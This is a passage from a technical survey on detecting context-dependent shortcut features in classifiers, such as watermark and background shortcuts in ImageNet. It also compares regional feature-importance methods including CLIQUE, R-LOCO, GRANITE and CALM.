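| What the network requires for "cow" | Only the background visible | Only the cow visible |
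|---|---|---|
| Either a cow or a pasture | cow | cow |
| A pasture | cow | not cow |
| A cow | not cow | cow |
| Both a cow and a pasture | not cow | not cow |

A search that finds a sufficient set in the background cannot distinguish the networks in the first two rows. Telling them apart requires masking the background while leaving the cow visible. In the first network, the pasture is a conditional feature because it affects the answer only when the cow is hidden or hard to recognise. Relying on the pasture in this way can be harmless in most photographs, but it can also make the network predict a cow in an empty field.

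A bordered 3 belongs in the last row because its label depends on both the digit and the border. A search for sufficient pixels should therefore keep some of each, but it may omit the border. If masked pixels are replaced with an average colour that is grey, and the network treats a grey border as dark, the digit alone will be sufficient for a dark-bordered 3. The search would then leave out the border, even though repainting it would change the network's output.

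### A watermark that favours one class

ImageNet has a natural shortcut that particularly affects the carton class. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues noticed that many training pictures of cartons had a Chinese watermark across the middle, usually the name of a carton factory or a contact person there. None of the carton pictures in the validation set, which researchers use for testing, had one. ResNet-50 classified only 48% of those cartons correctly, compared with 76% of images overall.

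They made a test set, ImageNet-W, by adding a translucent Chinese watermark to every validation image. The next table shows some of the results for 19 models, with changes in percentage points. The last column is the change in the probability of "carton", averaged over images from all classes.

| Model | Accuracy without watermark | Change, all classes | Change, cartons only | Change in probability of "carton" |
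|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | −26.7 | +40 | +7.56 |
| ResNet-50, trained on images with altered textures | 60.1% | −17.3 | +52 | +4.91 |
| RegNet (RG-32gf) | 80.8% | −14.1 | +32 | +3.74 |
| ViT-B/32 | 75.9% | −8.7 | +34 | +1.20 |
| MAE ViT-H/14 | 86.9% | −3.5 | +30 | +0.43 |
| CLIP ViT-H/14 | 77.9% | −3.6 | +16 | +0.03 |
| Average of all 19 models | 78.6% | −10.7 | +26.7 | +1.74 |

The watermark made every model less accurate overall but more accurate on cartons. The gain on cartons is good evidence of a shortcut, because a watermark that only covered part of the object would be expected to lower accuracy there too. The overall drop is weaker evidence of a shortcut. ResNet-50's accuracy fell by 26.7 points, while its average probability for "carton" rose by only 7.56 points, so some of its new errors probably had other causes, such as the watermark hiding the object.

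Cartons are one of 1,000 classes, so a 40-point gain on them adds only 0.04 points to overall accuracy. Because none of the carton images in the original validation set had a watermark, a heatmap or importance score computed from them could not have highlighted one.

CLIP, which learns from pictures and captions on the web, comes closest to treating the watermark as a conditional feature. For the version in the table, the watermark raised the probability of "carton" by 12 points on pictures of cartons, but by only 0.03 points over all images. Li and colleagues also found watermarked cartons in LAION, this version's training set.

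This difference does not prove that the model has learned a separate rule for cartons. If the watermark always tripled the odds of "carton", it would raise the probability from 30% to 56% for an image that might be a carton, but only from 0.05% to 0.15% for an image of a goldfish. Whether a feature appears conditional can therefore depend on whether one measures its effect on the model's raw scores, its probabilities or its final answers.

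Removing one shortcut may leave another in place or make it stronger. Training ResNet-50 on images with altered textures is meant to make it rely less on texture. As the table shows, this reduced the overall loss from the watermark but increased the gain on cartons from 40 points to 52. An auditor who checked only the overall loss could conclude that the network had become less dependent on the watermark, and would miss the increase on cartons.

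### Can people find an artifact they don't know about?

Someone who knew about the carton watermark could test for it directly, but it is harder to find a shortcut nobody suspects. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tests whether looking through explanations helps people find such shortcuts. This makes it relevant to natural images, although it is a controlled experiment with planted artifacts, unlike the horse and carton studies.

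They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. To train each flawed model, they added an artifact (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. To confirm that the model relied on the artifact, they added it to images that the model had not assigned to that class. They counted a model as flawed if this changed more than 85% of the predictions to the artifact's class, and as normal if it changed less than 10% for every artifact and class.

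When an X-ray contained the tag, the flawed models' heatmaps usually marked it. For hand X-rays, the similarity between these heatmaps and a map of the tag alone was 0.65 to 0.81 (1 means identical). But the normal models' heatmaps also marked the tag to some extent, with similarities of 0.46 to 0.61. All the methods had trouble with the blurred background, which has no distinct shape for a heatmap to highlight.

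A heatmap could not mark the tag when it was absent from the image. Adebayo and colleagues compared heatmaps from flawed and normal models on hand X-rays without the tag. The heatmaps differed for three of the four attribution methods, with similarity scores of only 0.35 to 0.39. But someone with only the flawed model could not make this comparison, and the differences do not show what the missing artifact looks like.

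They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Only some participants learned beforehand that the model might rely on artifacts. The control group saw only the predictions, and everyone else saw one of three kinds of explanation: SmoothGrad, which produces heatmaps; TCAV, which scores concepts a user defined in advance; or influence functions, which identify the training images that most affected a prediction. The table gives the median ratings, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

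| Explanation | Normal model, not warned | Normal model, warned | Flawed model, not warned | Flawed model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Among people who had not been warned, those who saw an explanation gave the flawed model a median rating of 3, compared with 4 in the control group. They were less enthusiastic but did not reject it. Influence functions may have made people more cautious in general, since those who saw them also gave the normal model a 3. Only people who had been warned and used TCAV rated the flawed model below the midpoint.

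SmoothGrad and TCAV were of some use, because they led people who had not been warned to give the flawed model a median rating one point lower than the normal one. But medians on a five-point scale are a coarse measure, and people may have given a lower rating without identifying the artifact. The study covered only images and a few explanation methods.

The planted artifacts were also easier to find than a conditional one would be, because each could change almost any prediction to the same class. With the bordered digits, someone might look through dozens of heatmaps before noticing that the border matters for a 3, and might then dismiss it as an error in the heatmap. Adebayo and colleagues advise computing heatmaps for images that contain the suspected artifact and for the class it favours, which requires already suspecting an artifact.

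### Hiding the object and hiding the background

More recent work tests how much a network can infer from the background when the object is missing. Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, uses a property of many image classifiers. They divide an image into a coarse grid, compute features for each cell, average the features over the grid and apply a linear formula to get a score for each class. Because the formula is linear, the image's scores z are the average of the scores Z_i that the same formula gives for the N separate cells:

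z = (1/N) Σ Z_i.

One can therefore see which class scores highest in each cell. Karjauv did this for five ImageNet networks, first with the whole image visible and then with either the object or the background masked. The middle two columns of the table show in how many of the cells containing the object the correct class scored highest. The last two show how often the correct class scored highest in at least one background cell.

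| Network | Object cells, whole image | Object cells, background masked | Any background cell, whole image | Any background cell, object masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet | 44.0% | 42.2% | 55.3% | 24.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 33.7% | 33.5% | 34.5% | 28.7% |
| ConvNeXt | 58.3% | 57.0% | 55.2% | 34.7% |
| Swin | 75.2% | 76.0% | 89.2% | 35.8% |
| MaxViT | 77.3% | 77.1% | 90.3% | 37.9% |

Some part of the background still indicated the correct class in 25–38% of images when the object was masked. Yet masking the background hardly affected the cells containing the object. We would expect this pattern if networks often recognise a class from either the object or its surroundings. However, these figures are averages, and a few classes that depend heavily on the background would barely change them.

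The background figures also use a lenient criterion, since a single cell with the correct class is enough, even if the network's answer for the whole image would be different. The networks have no "background" class, so some other class must score highest in every cell. In Swin and MaxViT, information also passes between distant cells, which probably explains why their background cells so often had the correct class when the object was visible.

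Masking needs a control, as the class "garden spider" shows. In one photograph, the cells over the web had "spider web" as their highest score. When Karjauv masked the spider, some of these cells changed to "garden spider". The same change occurred when he removed the spider with an image generator and then put the mask over the empty web, but not when he left the empty web unmasked. The mask must therefore have contributed to the change, whether or not the network also associates webs with spiders.

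### Hard-ImageNet

Some classes depend on their surroundings more than others. Hard-ImageNet consists of 15 ImageNet classes, including baseball player, that researchers selected because the context strongly influences predictions. Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, measured what share of a network's attribution lay outside the object:

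R = (absolute attribution outside the object) / (absolute attribution in the whole image).

They first corrected a flaw in an existing type of heatmap. Adding the same number to every class's score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a heatmap for one class can highlight regions that favour all classes equally. Their heatmaps use the differences between the score of the class of interest and the scores of the other classes, which removes anything the classes have in common.

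With ordinary training, 68.5% of ResNet-50's attribution on Hard-ImageNet was outside the object. In one picture of a baseball player, the playing field accounted for 61.4%. Setpal and Liu then trained networks with a loss function that penalises attribution outside the object, which reduced the average share to 35.9%. Because the loss directly penalises the quantity being measured, this reduction is not independent evidence that the networks had stopped using the context.

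Accuracy on images with new backgrounds is a better test. For ImageNet as a whole, they used ImageNet-BG, a set of images whose backgrounds other researchers had replaced:

| Training | Attribution outside the object, ImageNet-BG | Accuracy, original backgrounds | Accuracy, replaced backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 31.8% | 82.9% | 74.8% |
| With the penalty | 14.9% | 81.9% | 75.8% |

The penalty more than halved the share of attribution outside the object, but accuracy on replaced backgrounds improved by only about one point. It helped much more on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the bird during training, raising accuracy on birds with the wrong background from 41.7% to 73.3%. A high share of attribution on the background therefore does not indicate how much accuracy the network will lose when the background changes.

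Object and context are also harder to separate inside a network than in a photograph. Each cell of a convolutional network's final grid combines information from a large area of the image, so a cell over the baseball player may respond partly to the field around him, even if the surrounding cells have low attribution.

### Missing ground truth

Features in natural photographs often occur together. When Lapuschkin and colleagues compared horse pictures with and without hurdles, the neural network's performance seemed to depend on the hurdle, but its heatmaps marked the jumping horse and rider instead. Pictures with hurdles often show horses in mid-jump from the front, so the comparison probably measured the effect of the horse's pose. Sorting existing photographs can suggest a context in which a feature matters, but other differences between the groups may explain the result.

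Editing a photograph can isolate the feature, provided the edit itself does not change the prediction. To find out whether a background is a conditional shortcut, a researcher could combine two backgrounds, c and c′, with the object visible (o) and with it removed (∅). For the network's probability f of the correct class, the effects of the background are

f(o, c) − f(o, c′) with the object visible, and

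f(∅, c) − f(∅, c′) with the object removed.

If changing the background has almost no effect when the object is visible but a large effect when it is absent, the background matters only when the object is missing. If the change also has an effect when the object is small or partly hidden, the researcher can estimate how small or hidden the object must be before the background starts to matter.

Such an experiment can show how a network responds to a feature someone has thought of, but nobody has a complete list of the features in a natural dataset. The researchers who inspected heatmaps for all twenty PASCAL VOC classes missed the padding, which was found later, and other features may remain undiscovered. The experiment also cannot determine whether using the context is a mistake. A baseball field is reasonable evidence that a distant, blurred figure is a baseball player, but it would mislead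 a network if the figure were a groundskeeper.

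## Methods that report importance by context

Repainting a border or replacing a background can test a context that someone already suspects. To find contexts that nobody has suspected, many methods measure how a feature's effect differs from one input to the next, since such differences are the usual sign of a context. They then divide the inputs into regions where the effect is more uniform.

### Heterogeneity of effects

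The local effect of a feature compares the model's output at one value of the feature with its average output over all values of that feature, while the rest of the input stays fixed:

h(x_j, x_−j) = f(x_j, x_−j) − E[f(X_j, x_−j)].

The heterogeneity of the feature in a region R is the variance of these effects across the inputs in R, averaged over the feature's values:

H_j(R) = E[(h(X_j, X_−j) − μ_R(X_j))²].

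Here μ_R(x_j) is the average effect of the value x_j in the region. Heterogeneity is zero if changing the feature has the same effect on every input in the region. GADGET, a method by Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, splits the inputs repeatedly, each time choosing the split that most reduces heterogeneity.

In the exact model of the bordered digits, a dark border has a local effect of 0.5 on a 3 and −0.5 on an 8, and a bright border has the opposite effects. Both effects are zero on the other eight digits. The average effect is also zero, so the border's heterogeneity is 0.2 × 0.5² = 0.05. The table shows how much heterogeneity remains after different splits on the central digit, with each region weighted by its size.

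| Regions | Remaining heterogeneity of the border |
|---|---|
| All digits together | 0.050 |
| 0–2 and 3–9 | 0.050 |
| 0–4 and 5–9 | 0.040 |
| 3 and all others | 0.022 |
| 3, 8 and all others | 0 |

The second row shows no improvement because the 3 and the 8 are still in the same group. An algorithm that tries splitting off each digit in turn would separate the 3 or the 8 first and the other one next. It can find these two digits without being given them in advance, but only if the digit is one of the features it can split on.

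### CLIQUE

The method introduced in *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations*, CLIQUE, doesn't build regions. It scores each feature on each input by how much the model's error grows when the feature changes:

1. Divide the data into parts, usually five, and train one model without each part.
2. For each input, measure the error of the model that did not train on it.
3. Replace feature j with M values (25 in the experiments) taken at regular steps through its distribution, and leave the other features alone.
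4. Subtract the original error from the average error after replacement.

In symbols, the score of feature j on input i is

V_ij = (1/M) Σ_m L(f(x_i with value m for feature j), y_i) − L(f(x_i), y_i).

If the prediction for an input does not depend on a feature, the feature's score on that input is exactly zero. With exact models and an error of 0 or 1, the border scores 0 on a 1 and 0.5 on a 3. For the network that cannot tell a 3 from an 8, the border's overall permutation score was zero, but the border scores −0.5 on 3s and 0.5 on 8s.

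A feature can score zero even if the model uses it. For example, if an ordinary digit classifier labels an image of a 3 as a 5, and changing one pixel makes it label the image as a 7, both labels are wrong and the error may not change.

The paper tested CLIQUE on simulated data with 400 training examples. In one test, the label is 1 only if two features both exceed −1/3, so when the second feature is below that value, the first has no effect and its scores should be zero. With each method's scores rescaled so that the largest was 1, the average size of the first feature's scores on these inputs was 0.009 for CLIQUE, 0.232 for Shapley values and 0.411 for LIME. In four comparisons of this kind, CLIQUE's average was at most 0.043, while every other method's was at least 0.164.

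These figures measure only false positives, and the paper warns against reading them as a general ranking. LIME did much better when it gave more weight to nearby inputs, but there is no accepted way to choose that weighting without knowing the right answer. A version of the local permutation score of Casalicchio and colleagues was also tested, and it averaged 0.418 in the first test. According to the paper, that version leaves the feature unchanged and shuffles all the others. Replacing only the feature, as in the calculation for the bordered digits, would also give a score of zero wherever the model does not use it.

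The digit test used a random forest on images of 8 by 8 pixels. The pixel x4y6 (named by its coordinates) was most important for 3s and 9s. It is 0 in more than 80% of those digits and in less than 60% of the others, so a 0 there makes a 3 or a 9 more likely. Its neighbour x3y6 was especially important for 6s. Each pixel mattered more when the other had a low value, so importance depended on more than the label. The importance of x4y6 also varied among the 5s, perhaps because people write them in different ways, and an average for the class would hide this variation.

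These results suggest that CLIQUE's scores depend on how unusual a feature's value is. If only 10% of borders were bright, replacing the border of a bright-bordered 3 would give a dark one 90% of the time, so the border would score 0.9. On a dark-bordered 3 it would score 0.1, although switching the border between bright and dark changes the answer in both cases.

An analyst also has to decide how to group the scores. In a test on 1,030 concrete samples, researchers split them at an age of 75 days after looking at the model's overall response to age. The amount of cement was on average 1.68 times as important in the younger samples. Another analyst might not have grouped the samples by age.

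### R-LOCO applied to the bordered digits

R-LOCO, the alternative to local Shapley values that Amoukou and Brunel propose, groups the inputs automatically. It takes the following steps:

1. Train a model with all features, and one more model without each feature.
2. For each input, record how much worse the prediction gets when each feature is missing. This gives one number per feature.
3. Cluster the inputs by these numbers instead of by their original features.
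4. Average the numbers within each cluster, and use the averages as the explanation of every input in it.

For the bordered digits, let the label be 1 for odd and 0 for even, and measure the squared error. The model with both features makes no errors. Without the digit, the best model answers 0.5 for every image, and without the border it answers 0.5 only for 3s and 8s. The second step therefore gives:

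| Images | Added error without the digit | Added error without the border |
|---|---|---|
| 3s and 8s | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Other digits | 0.25 | 0 |

Clustering these pairs of numbers separates the 3s and 8s from the other digits without anyone specifying the groups in advance. The border's regional importance is 0.25 for the 3s and 8s and 0 for the other digits, compared with an overall average of 0.05.

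Accuracy would work less well than squared error. If the model without the border always answered as though the border were dark, its accuracy would drop only on the bright-bordered 3s and 8s. The clusters would then separate bright-bordered 3s from dark-bordered 3s.

R-LOCO can also assign new inputs to the wrong cluster, because it uses distance in the original features. Suppose the digit is a number in a column and R-LOCO compares average distances. A 7 is on average 2.5 away from a 3 or an 8 but 3.25 away from the digits in its own cluster, so R-LOCO would put it with the 3s and 8s. Taken literally, the paper's formula would favour small clusters even more, because it adds up the distances instead of averaging them. A decision tree trained to predict the clusters from the features would avoid this problem. Amoukou and Brunel use such a tree to describe their clusters, but not to assign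 new inputs.

R-LOCO doesn't separate the 3s from the 8s either, because squaring the error discards the direction of the border's effect. Amoukou and Brunel discuss a similar failure. If the output is X₂ when X₁ is positive or zero and −X₂ when it is negative, the squared differences are the same on both sides. They suggest including the signed differences too, but this doesn't solve the problem in their example. The inputs (−1, 1) and (1, −1) come from different sides but have the same output, −1, and the same squared and signed differences. For the bordered digits, signed differences would separate odd images from even ones but still group bright-bordered 8s with dark-bordered 3s.

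### How well R-LOCO finds the regions

Amoukou and Brunel tested R-LOCO on three formulas with known regions. The first is their example in which the sign of X₆ determines which two features the model adds. The second is similar but includes squares and roots, and the third has products of features and two switches. For each input with k active features, they counted how many of them were in the method's top k.

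| Method | First formula | Second formula | Third formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO | 97% | 86% | 67% |
| R-LOCO, given the true regions | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| R-LOCO, clustering the original inputs | 89% | 74% | 65% |
| LOCO over the whole dataset | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| LIME | 53% | 43% | 44% |
| Shapley values | 41% | 30% | 44% |

On the third formula, R-LOCO would have scored much higher with the right regions, so finding them was the difficult part. The test left out the switching variables, such as X₆, which determine which other features matter, so it doesn't show whether R-LOCO would list them. Jointly trained selectors tend to omit such variables.

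They also used two real datasets and replaced the highest-ranked features with zeros. On the Diabetes data, predictions worsened most when R-LOCO chose the features. On the California data, R-LOCO did best for the top three features, but another regional method did slightly better after that. Replacing features with zeros can create inputs unlike the training data, so these results are weaker evidence than the formulas.

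### GRANITE

Explanation methods often disagree about the same model. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) traces this disagreement to interactions and correlations between features, and looks for regions where the methods agree. To find interactions, it compares a feature's pure effect, which averages over all other features, with its full effect, which keeps the other features at their actual values.

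Their example is f = 3X₁X₂ + X₃ + 2X₄, where X₂ is −1 or 1 with equal probability. The pure effect of X₁ is zero because its effects at X₂ = −1 and X₂ = 1 cancel, while its full effect is 3X₁X₂. After the data are split on X₂, the pure and full effects are both −3X₁ where X₂ = −1 and both 3X₁ where X₂ = 1.

The algorithm works as follows:

1. Compute the model's output for every combination of one input's value of a feature with another input's remaining features.
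2. Try up to 40 splits on each feature, and recompute the pure and full effects within the resulting regions.
3. Keep the split that leaves the least total disagreement across all features, and repeat within each region.
4. Stop at a maximum depth or when regions would contain fewer than 20 inputs, then undo splits that achieved too little.

This procedure might split the bordered digits by border rather than by digit. On a 3 or an 8, the pure effect differs from the full effect for both the digit and the border, and a single split on the border removes both differences. GRANITE would then report two regions, dark and bright, with the digit determining the answer in each. This describes the rule correctly, but the border has an importance of zero in both regions because it never varies there. A reader who looked only at the regional scores, and not at how GRANITE had defined the regions,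 would miss the conditional feature.

Similarly, in data on hourly bike rentals from 2011 and 2012, whether a day was a working day mattered only through interactions, and GRANITE split on it. Rentals peaked during the rush hours on working days and in the afternoon on other days. In the early morning, no feature was important. Later in the day, temperature mattered more than the year on days off, but less on working days.

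The table shows how much disagreement remained for a gradient boosting model, which combines many small decision trees. Herbinger and colleagues chose the splits on training data and measured disagreement on test data. Each additional level can double the number of regions.

| Explanations compared | One level of splits | Two levels | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence and the curves for single inputs | 30% | 12% | 4% |
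| Permutation importance and its version without interactions | 42% | 16% | 6% |
| Partial dependence and its conditional version | 36% | 16% | 11% |
| Unrestricted and conditional permutation importance | 26% | 6% | 3% |

The last two rows concern correlated features. The algorithm can search for regions where the features are almost uncorrelated, so that ordinary permutation creates fewer impossible combinations of values.

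GRANITE minimises disagreement directly, so these reductions show that it works as designed, but not that the explanations are right. It works best when effects change abruptly, since describing a gradual change may take many regions.

### Additive models with conditional effects

The previous methods explain an existing model or dataset. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) builds the contexts into the model itself. An ordinary additive model has one curve per feature and adds up their values, so it cannot represent an interaction. A conditionally additive local model (CALM) can have several curves per feature and uses the other features to choose between them:

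g(E[Y | x]) = β₀ + Σ_j f_j^(r)(x_j), with r = r_j(x_−j).

Here g converts the prediction to the scale on which the model sums its terms, β₀ is a constant, and r_j is a small decision tree that selects the curve for feature j. In a CALM of the bike rentals, 8 am adds 246 rentals to the prediction on a working day and subtracts 122 on a day off.

Training begins by fitting an unrestricted model, by default a gradient boosting model, to the data. For each feature with above-median heterogeneity in that model, the algorithm grows a tree that reduces that heterogeneity. It then keeps only the trees that noticeably improve an additive approximation of the unrestricted model. Finally, it fits all the curves to the original data.

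For the bordered digits, one possible tree gives the border three curves, one for 3s, one for 8s and a flat one for the other digits. Another gives the digit two curves, one for each border. Either tree alone can represent the whole rule, so the algorithm would keep only one. The first shows directly that the border matters for two digits, while with the second, readers have to compare the two curves and notice that they differ only at 3 and 8.

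The paper compares CALM with other models on 24 datasets. CALM was more accurate than a standard additive model on 11 and about equal on 13. Against a model that adds surfaces for pairs of features, it was better on one, about equal on 12 and worse on 11. It was less accurate than gradient boosting on 15.

CALM can be much more accurate than pairwise and ordinary additive models when more than two features interact. In one simulation, the signs of two features determined the curve of a third. CALM explained 99.0% of the variance, compared with 71.1% for the pairwise model and 47.6% for the ordinary additive model.

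In a small user study, 25 people answered questions about how the hour affects bike rentals. They got 54% right with CALM's curves and 34% right with the pairwise model's heatmaps. The study did not balance the order in which people saw the two, so practice may have influenced the result.

CALM makes the predictions itself, so its curves describe exactly what it does, but they do not explain a different network trained on the same data. CALM also cannot find an interaction that the unrestricted model missed.

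### Many good models instead of one

An importance score for one model may not apply to another that predicts equally well. *All Models Are Wrong, but Many Are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2019) introduced model class reliance, the range of a feature's importance across all well-performing models of a given type. In *Feature Importance via Sets of Locally Performant Linear Models*, Tohidian, Hill and colleagues (2026) compute this range in a neighbourhood of one input where the behaviour of the model or the data is stable. They report that it reveals local patterns that global methods miss.

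The bordered digits show why the neighbourhood matters. If 3s and 8s made up only 1% of the images, a model that ignored the border would still be right 99.5% of the time. It would probably count as well-performing, so the border's range would include zero. Among the 3s alone, the same model would be right half the time and would drop out of the comparison, so the range would include only models that use the border.

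### Differences between the methods

The four main methods differ in what they require and what they explain:

| Method | Must the context be known? | Correlated features | Data needed | What it explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIQUE | Not for the scores, but the analyst chooses how to group them | Can create unrealistic inputs | No regions, but each training part needs examples of the context | Models refitted without each part of the data |
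| R-LOCO | No | Duplicated features can all score near zero | Enough inputs per cluster for a stable average | The labels, or a model's predictions if they replace the labels |
| GRANITE | No, but it must be a combination of the given features | Can search for regions with weaker correlations | At least 20 inputs per region by default | A given model |
| CALM | No, but it must be a combination of the given features | The paper recommends a different measure of effects if correlations are strong | Enough inputs to fit each curve | Itself |

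Correlation can also make it unclear what the context is. In one of CLIQUE's tests, on predicting where a species of lichen grows, conifer age had almost no importance where minimum temperatures were low. But minimum temperature was strongly correlated with elevation (−0.978) and vapour pressure (0.997). The same result could describe high places or places with dry air, and no importance score can show which of the three is responsible.

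R-LOCO needs only a fixed table of inputs and outputs, which is useful when nobody can query the model but makes the method less suitable for showing what a particular model uses. Suppose a model uses height in centimetres but not height in inches. A new model trained to reproduce its outputs without the centimetres can use the inches instead, so R-LOCO would give both columns a score of zero. GRANITE can detect the difference by changing each column separately.

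### Regions found by chance

An algorithm that tries many splits may find one that looks good by chance. For the ten features of the bike data, GRANITE can consider up to 400 splits at each step. The random-forest score for a known context is simpler, because the analyst names one context and can test it by shuffling.

The risk is smaller when a method queries a fixed model, since the same input always gives the same output. If a border changes a network's answer on 3s, that effect is real for the network, but the network may have learned the interaction from noise. An accurate explanation of the network would then not describe a real pattern in the data. The GADGET paper includes a permutation-based procedure for detecting interactions, and pruning removes splits that achieve little.

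Another check is to retrain on different data and see whether the same regions appear. CALM reports this check for 376 features. Five models trained on overlapping parts of the data produced the same whole tree for a feature in 71% of cases. This figure includes features that none of the five models split, so agreement may be lower for trees that contain splits.

Chance can inflate R-LOCO's scores more directly. R-LOCO groups inputs by their added errors and then averages the same errors within each group. If the errors are partly random, clustering can group inputs whose added errors are high by chance, which gives a useless feature a high importance score. The three formulas do not test for this problem because their outputs contain no noise. Defining the regions with one set of inputs and calculating the scores with another would largely prevent the problem.

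### Rare contexts

Regions do not eliminate dilution, because an algorithm has to detect a context before it can report it. Suppose again that 3s and 8s make up 1% of the images. GRANITE's experiments used 1,000 inputs to find regions, and a sample of that size would contain only about ten 3s and 8s. With a minimum of 20 inputs per region, these digits could not have a region of their own. The algorithm could still split on the border, but this would remove so little disagreement that pruning might undo the split.

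CALM's default settings also exclude rare contexts. CALM keeps a tree only if adding it lets the additive approximation explain at least one percentage point more of the unrestricted model's variance. For the exact model's probabilities, the gain from the border's tree equals the proportion of images that are 3s or 8s. CALM would therefore drop the tree if 3s and 8s made up less than 1% of the images, even though the tree is right about every 3 and 8.

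Lower thresholds would let in more accidental regions. For a fixed model, it is better to collect more inputs or balance the sample, for example by including equal numbers of each digit. Balancing works only if someone thinks to do it by digit, because balancing by label would leave the 3s and 8s as rare as before. If the question is about the data instead of the model, more labelled examples may be necessary.

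### From tables to images

GRANITE, R-LOCO and CALM were developed and tested on tables, whose columns usually have a meaning, so a region can have a clear description such as "on working days". A split on a pixel, such as "where x3y6 is below 7.5", means very little to a reader, and a region of handwritten 3s would require many such conditions because people write the digit in different places and styles.

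One could instead give the algorithm columns for recognisable concepts, such as the digit and the brightness of the border. Herbinger and colleagues suggest extending GRANITE in this way. The algorithm could then find that the border matters for 3s and 8s, but only if the digit was among the listed concepts. If the list contained only "odd" and "even", no split on those concepts could separate the 3s and 8s from the other digits.

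Clustering doesn't require such a list. A person can look at the images in an R-LOCO cluster and notice that they are all 3s and 8s, much as people found the copyright tag on horse pictures by inspecting clusters of heatmaps. But the pattern a person notices may not be the real reason for the grouping, so they would still have to test it by editing images.

The features being scored need grouping too. CLIQUE's digit test, the only one of these tests on images, treated each of the 64 pixels as a separate feature. Because the border's pixels are redundant with one another, each could score near zero, even in an image of a 3, unless someone first grouped them into one feature.
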